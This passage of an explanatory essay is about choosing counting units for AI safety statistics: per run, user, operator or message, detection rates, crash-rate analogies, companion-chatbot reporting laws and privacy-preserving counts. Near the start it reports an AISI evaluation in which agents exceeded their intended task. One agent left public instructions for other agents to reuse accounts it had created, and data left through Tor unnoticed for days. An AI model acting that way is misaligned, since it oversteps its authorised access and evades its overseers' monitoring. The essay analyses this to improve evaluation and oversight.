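| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5's 17 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. If they had fallen at random across the runs, we would expect them to affect about 14. Because the actions clustered within runs, treating each one as a separate failure would exaggerate the amount of evidence.

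The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 cases as "a few connected behaviours", most of them from one agent's sustained line of activity. The 21% for Mythos 5 may therefore result from very few initial decisions.

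All 122 runs also had the same operator. In some of them, an error in the instructions made the challenge look solvable only by going beyond the intended task. AISI suspects that models are more likely to do this when a task is nearly impossible, though some agents did it even when they had the information they needed. An operator who made the same mistake in a commercial product could cause similar failures in thousands of runs for hundreds of unrelated users, so neither the runs nor the users would be independent units.

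The five models with no detected incidents provide only weak reassurance. Their 44 runs together give an upper bound of about 7% per run if we treat the five as one model. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 28% for a single model, even if the runs are independent. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

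The right unit for a bound depends on what causes the failure. If the failure comes from random variation in the model's output, separate runs may be close to independent. If it depends on a user's habits or state of mind, the unit is the user. If it depends on an operator's tools, permissions or instructions, 10,000 clean runs from one operator count as a single observation. Clean records from 20 operators would put the upper bound on the share of operators with failures at about 14%, however many runs each operator had.

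### Events that nobody detected

Every bound so far assumes that the developer would have noticed an event. When a medical study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

If the developer detects each event with probability d, independently of other events, the upper bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). With a detection rate of 10% and a clean record from 1,000 users, the upper bound on the affected share is 3% instead of 0.3%. If a monitor cannot detect a kind of failure, d is zero for that kind and the record sets no limit on it, however large n is.

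In one search of about 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no signs that a user had, for example, made a value judgement that wasn't authentically their own and later regretted it. The rule of three would give an upper bound on the rate of one in 500,000 conversations. But if only one case in 100 leaves a recognisable sign in the conversation, the bound is one in 5,000. Sharma and colleagues caution that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none.

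AISI's incident also went unnoticed at first. It began on July 25, 2026, but AISI discovered it only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour, because their apparently clean records may also contain unnoticed events.

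Drug regulators face a similar problem once a medicine is on the market. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that their guidance advises against classifying a side effect's frequency by the rate of voluntary reports. An AI developer that relies on complaints would have the same problem because an unknown share of affected users never complain.

Failures can also go unnoticed most often in the part of the record that matters most. In the example of eight-hour tasks, all the relevant use comes from ten heavy users, who may check only the final result. If they notice only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 6% to 12% per task, even when the tasks are independent. If two of the ten users review nothing, their ten tasks add no evidence but still count as clean runs.

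## Which unit suits which claim, and what should a developer report?

A developer needs a rate per interaction to show that its chatbot rarely produces harmful text, and a rate per user to show that it harms few people. The choice of unit also matters in road safety, where older drivers can look more dangerous than younger ones when researchers count crashes per mile, but not per driver.

### Crashes per driver and per mile

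In a 2002 paper, Hakamies-Blomqvist, Raitanen and O'Neill compared 1,559 Finnish drivers aged 65 or over with 310 aged 26 to 40. Both groups had about 0.1 crashes per driver. Per million kilometres, the older drivers had 10.8 crashes and the younger ones 8.3, although chance could explain that difference. If the per-driver rates were exactly equal, the older drivers must have driven about 23% less on average.

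When Hakamies-Blomqvist and colleagues compared people in two age groups who drove similar distances each year, they found no evidence that risk rose with age. In both groups, people who drove less had more crashes per kilometre, a pattern researchers call low-mileage bias.

Suppose drivers of any age who cover 5,000 km a year have 20 crashes per million kilometres, and those who cover 20,000 km have five. Everyone then averages 0.1 crashes a year. If 80% of older drivers but only 20% of younger ones drive the shorter distance, older drivers have 12.5 crashes per million kilometres and younger ones 5.9. Age appears to double the risk per kilometre, but makes no difference among people who drive the same amount.

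Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, argued that crashes don't rise in proportion to distance, so the usual reading of a per-mile crash rate exaggerates the risk of groups that drive little, including teenagers and the elderly. One reason is that people who drive little do much of their driving on busy city streets, while people who drive a lot cover most of their distance on motorways, where driving is simpler.

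Older drivers also differ greatly from each other. *Survey of older licence holders* found that, among 2,000 Australian drivers aged 65 or over, those who drove 20 km a week or less crashed about ten times as often per kilometre as those who drove 200 km or more. Someone who drives a tenth as far at ten times the rate has the same number of crashes. In Dutch survey data, most drivers aged 75 or over were, if anything, safer than other drivers who drove as far each year. The exceptions drove less than 3,000 km a year and made up just over a tenth of the older group.

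Later research complicated this reassuring result. *Findings from the Candrive/Ozcandrive study* reports that older people who drove little also did worse on many performance measures, and that reduced fitness to drive explains part of their higher crash risk. If poor health makes people drive less, comparing only people with the same mileage removes some of the risk researchers were trying to measure. *Characteristics and risks of drivers with low annual distance driven* also disputes that the per-kilometre rate overestimates the risk of older drivers as a group, because older drivers who drive more keep their own risk low.

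Many of these studies also rely on drivers' own estimates of their mileage. A person who drives 6,000 km a year but reports 3,000 appears to have twice their true crash rate, and may end up in the low-mileage group by mistake.

*Analysis of Accident Rates by Age, Gender, and Time of Day*, which uses American travel data from 1990, treats crashes per mile as a measure of risk while driving, and crashes per licensed driver or per capita as measures of how much a group contributes to the overall accident problem.

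*If you double your mileage do you double your accident risk* offers four possible reasons why crashes rise less than mileage. People who drive a lot may use safer roads, improve with practice or take extra care, and poor drivers may avoid driving. Similarly, if light users of a chatbot have a higher failure rate per message, that may be because they ask about riskier subjects, or because people who had bad experiences left before becoming heavy users.

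### The case for counting messages

A per-message rate most directly measures how often a model fails on a given mix of requests. A developer can calculate it without linking a person's conversations to each other, and can compare two versions of a model by giving both the same requests. It also suits harms to people other than the user. If a chatbot writes phishing emails, the number of emails matters more than the number of users who asked for them.

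But the rate changes when the traffic changes. In the invented service, ten professional users with harmless requests lowered it by a third without making anyone safer. Developers can correct for this by standardising, as epidemiologists do when they compare death rates in an old population and a young one. Developers would calculate the failure rate for each kind of task and combine the rates in fixed proportions, so a surge in programming requests would no longer lower the overall rate. This works only if the categories separate risky requests from safe ones, and the standardised rate still doesn't show which users received the failures.

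### The case for counting people

The weekly per-user rate measures harm the way public health researchers measure how common a condition is. It also depends on how much people use the product. If a company redesigns its app so that everyone sends twice as many messages, without changing the model, the per-message rate stays the same, but almost twice as many people get a harmful reply each week.

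A developer might object that this makes a useful product look dangerous just because people like it. The objection is fair if the figure is meant to describe the model. But if the claim is about how many people the service harms, the increase is real, and a per-message rate would not show it.

A harder objection to answer is that the per-user rate counts someone who gets one harmful reply the same as someone who gets 400. Someone who gets harmful replies every day may be in far more danger than someone who gets one and ignores it. The developer therefore needs to publish the number of harmful replies per affected user as well.

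### The case for counting by group

The overall per-user and per-interaction rates can both stay flat while harm increases among the people most at risk. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable and 5% of them get a harmful reply each week, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The overall weekly per-user rate is about 0.15%. If an update doubles the vulnerable group's rate to 10% and halves everyone else's to 0.05%, the overall rate is still about 0.15%.

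Group rates are easy to manipulate, because a developer that sees the data first can choose cut-offs that make the results look good. Setting the cut-offs in advance mostly solves this. Small groups are a harder problem. If a developer follows 300 vulnerable users for a week and finds no harmful replies, the weekly rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three.

Developers also have to find out who is vulnerable. They can group people by level of use without knowing anything about their health, but heavy use is a poor proxy for vulnerability. Inferring a mental illness from someone's messages is intrusive and often wrong. It is better to recruit volunteers who fill in health questionnaires and agree to share their chat logs, although the most unwell people may be the least likely to volunteer.

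### Matching the unit to the claim

| Claim | Suitable unit | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The service produces little harmful output | Number of harmful replies, with the per-message rate | Harmless traffic lowers the rate but not the number |
| The service harms few people | People with at least one event in a stated period | Repeated harm to one person counts once |
| The worst-off group is safe enough | Rates within that group | The group is small, or the developer has missed some of its members |
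| A determined attacker will probably fail | Time or attempts that a skilled red team needs, counted across all accounts | Idle attempts by curious people lower the success rate |
| The model won't misbehave in a new context | Number of distinct deployments or kinds of task without an incident | Thousands of similar runs look like broad evidence |

The claim about new contexts is the hardest to support with any count of past use, because such a count can't include them. A developer making this claim also needs tests that resemble the new context and a reason to think the model will behave the same way there.

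A safety case should state its risk threshold in the same unit as its claim. For example, a per-message rate below 0.1% doesn't show that no more than one user in 1,000 will get a harmful reply each week. In the invented service, where people average 38 messages a week, the per-message rate would have to be below about 0.0026% to guarantee that.

### Laws that count crisis referrals

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), already sets a reporting unit for chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service. Starting on July 1, 2027, they must report each year how many of these referral notices they issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

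The law requires operators to report how many notices they show, not how many people receive them. If one chatbot shows one notice to each of 1,000 users and another shows 20 notices to each of 50 users, both operators report 1,000. They don't have to report their total number of users or messages, so readers can't tell whether 1,000 notices is a lot for either service.

The count of notices can rise even when no more people are in crisis. The chatbot may have started repeating the notice after every message, or the operator may have improved its detection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a chatbot treated a user's vague remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. An operator whose chatbot misses such remarks will report fewer notices than one whose chatbot recognises them.

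SB 243 also limits the report to the listed items and bars personal information. An operator therefore can't add even an anonymous count of the people who received notices to the report, though the reporting section doesn't stop it from publishing that count elsewhere.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required counts of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. That would have separated users' distress from the system's behaviour. Built In says lawmakers also removed a requirement to report how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts and how often this led to a suicide or an attempt. Some safety advocates withdrew their support because of the changes.

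*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that 12 states have passed laws on companion chatbots and that all 12 require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. At least three of the other laws, in Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, use much the same count as California's (Oregon Legislative Assembly, *Senate Bill 1546*, 2026; Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*; Hunton, *Hawaii Enacts AI Companion Disclosure and Safety Law*).

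| State | What operators count | Where they report it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis referral notices issued | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 1, 2027 |
| Oregon | Times a referral was provided | Public website | By December 31 each year |
| Washington | Crisis referral notices issued | Operator's websites and apps | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Hawaii | Crisis-intervention referrals issued | State Behavioral Health Administration | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |

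A law can also require a count of users. Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, transparency reports from large social networks and similar services may have to include the number of users "assumed to have encountered" illegal or harmful content, wording that allows for an estimate.

California also uses a per-person unit in its penalties. Under SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 200 children could therefore cost an operator $1 million, and the operator can't estimate that liability from a count of notices. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law leaves SB 243's reporting section unchanged.

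Another California bill, AB 1988, would come closer to measuring repeated distress. Under the April 2026 version, described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), a chatbot would have to pause the conversation after a user's second credible crisis expression within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Operators would have to record every such expression and every pause. Since each pause requires two expressions from the same user, the number of pauses would give some idea of how often distress recurs.

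### A minimal report

A short public report could avoid most of these ambiguities if it included:

- the per-message rate and the per-user rate for the same event, with the time window and a note on whether "users" means people or accounts
- the number of users and messages at each level of use, with cut-offs set in advance
- both rates for each of those groups
- the average number of events per affected user
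- the detector's precision and recall, and how the developer measured them.

The table below shows how most of this might look for one week on a larger version of the invented service, with a million users.

| | Light users | Medium users | Heavy users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 900,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages | 9 million | 9 million | 20 million | 38 million |
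| Harmful replies | 900 | 900 | 4,000 | 5,800 |
| Users with at least one | 890 | 850 | 1,000 | 2,740 |
| Per-message rate | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.020% | 0.015% |
| Weekly per-user rate | 0.10% | 0.94% | 10% | 0.27% |
| Harmful replies per affected user | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

A heavy user is about 100 times as likely as a light user to get a harmful reply that week, but only twice as likely per message, so most of the difference comes from heavy users receiving more replies. If every message to a heavy user had an independent 0.02% chance of a harmful reply, about 3,300 heavy users would have had one. The last row shows that only 1,000 did, so either some heavy users are at much higher risk than others or harmful replies come in runs. The developer should find out which.

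Recall is the hardest item to measure. Suppose the detector missed as many harmful replies as it found. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would then contain only one or two of the missed replies. The developer would do better to check more of the messages the detector almost flagged and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The developer should also measure recall separately for each group, since a detector that works well on short conversations may fail on a heavy user's long ones.

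### Counting people without keeping their histories

To calculate an exact per-user figure, a developer must link each person's messages. This raises a serious privacy concern, which is why Sharma and colleagues analysed single transcripts. A record that an account sent 12 suicidal messages is sensitive even without their text, and someone could steal it or demand it in court.

A developer that refuses to link conversations can still publish an upper limit on the per-user rate by multiplying the per-message rate by the mean number of messages per user. For the million users in the table, the limit is 0.58%, about twice the true 0.27%. The calculation needs only the total numbers of harmful replies, messages and active users, but it can't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly.

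A developer can measure repetition by linking each user's messages briefly and keeping only counts. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that SB 243 will require logs good enough to count referrals accurately. Adding a scrambled user identifier to each log entry would let an operator count people as well. An automated classifier would check each message, and the system would update that user's counts of messages sent and messages flagged. At the end of the week, the system would add these counts to the group totals, then delete them along with the secret key used to scramble the identifiers. Nobody would need to read a conversation to produce the totals, and nobody could link a user's counts from one week to the next.

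The developer then couldn't calculate a yearly per-user rate, because that requires recognising the same person for a year. It could instead estimate the rate by following a small random sample of consenting users. Measuring detection error also requires people to read some messages, though reviewers don't need to know which account sent them.

Totals are enough even for a standard error that allows for clustering. With mᵢ for user i's messages, Sᵢ for the harmful replies to them and R for the overall per-message rate, the sum in the delta-method formula expands to:

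Σ(Sᵢ − R × mᵢ)² = ΣSᵢ² − 2RΣSᵢmᵢ + R²Σmᵢ²

The developer can publish the three sums on the right instead of a row for each user, and anyone can then calculate the standard error.

Published totals can still reveal something about an individual, especially when one person accounts for most of a total. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise to each total, in proportion to the most that any one person could change it. One person can change the number of affected users by at most one, but could change the number of harmful replies by hundreds. At a common level of protection (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the number of affected users. For the number of harmful replies, it is about 280 if the developer counts at most 200 replies per person.

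In the table, that noise would barely affect the figure of 1,000 affected heavy users, but it would add an error of about 7% to the count of their 4,000 harmful replies. Counting at most 20 replies per person would cut the noise to a tenth, but it would understate the harm to the people who suffer most. A per-user count is therefore easier to publish safely than a count of messages, although it requires more linking inside the company. The protection weakens with each new report on the same people, which is a reason to publish quarterly instead of weekly.

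Very small groups are the hardest to report. Leaving them out protects their members but could hide the few users who bear most of the risk. The developer could merge small groups in the public report and show the separate figures to an independent auditor. SB 1119 has a similar arrangement for child safety. Auditors get access to an operator's documentation, the operator publishes a high-level summary, and any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential.
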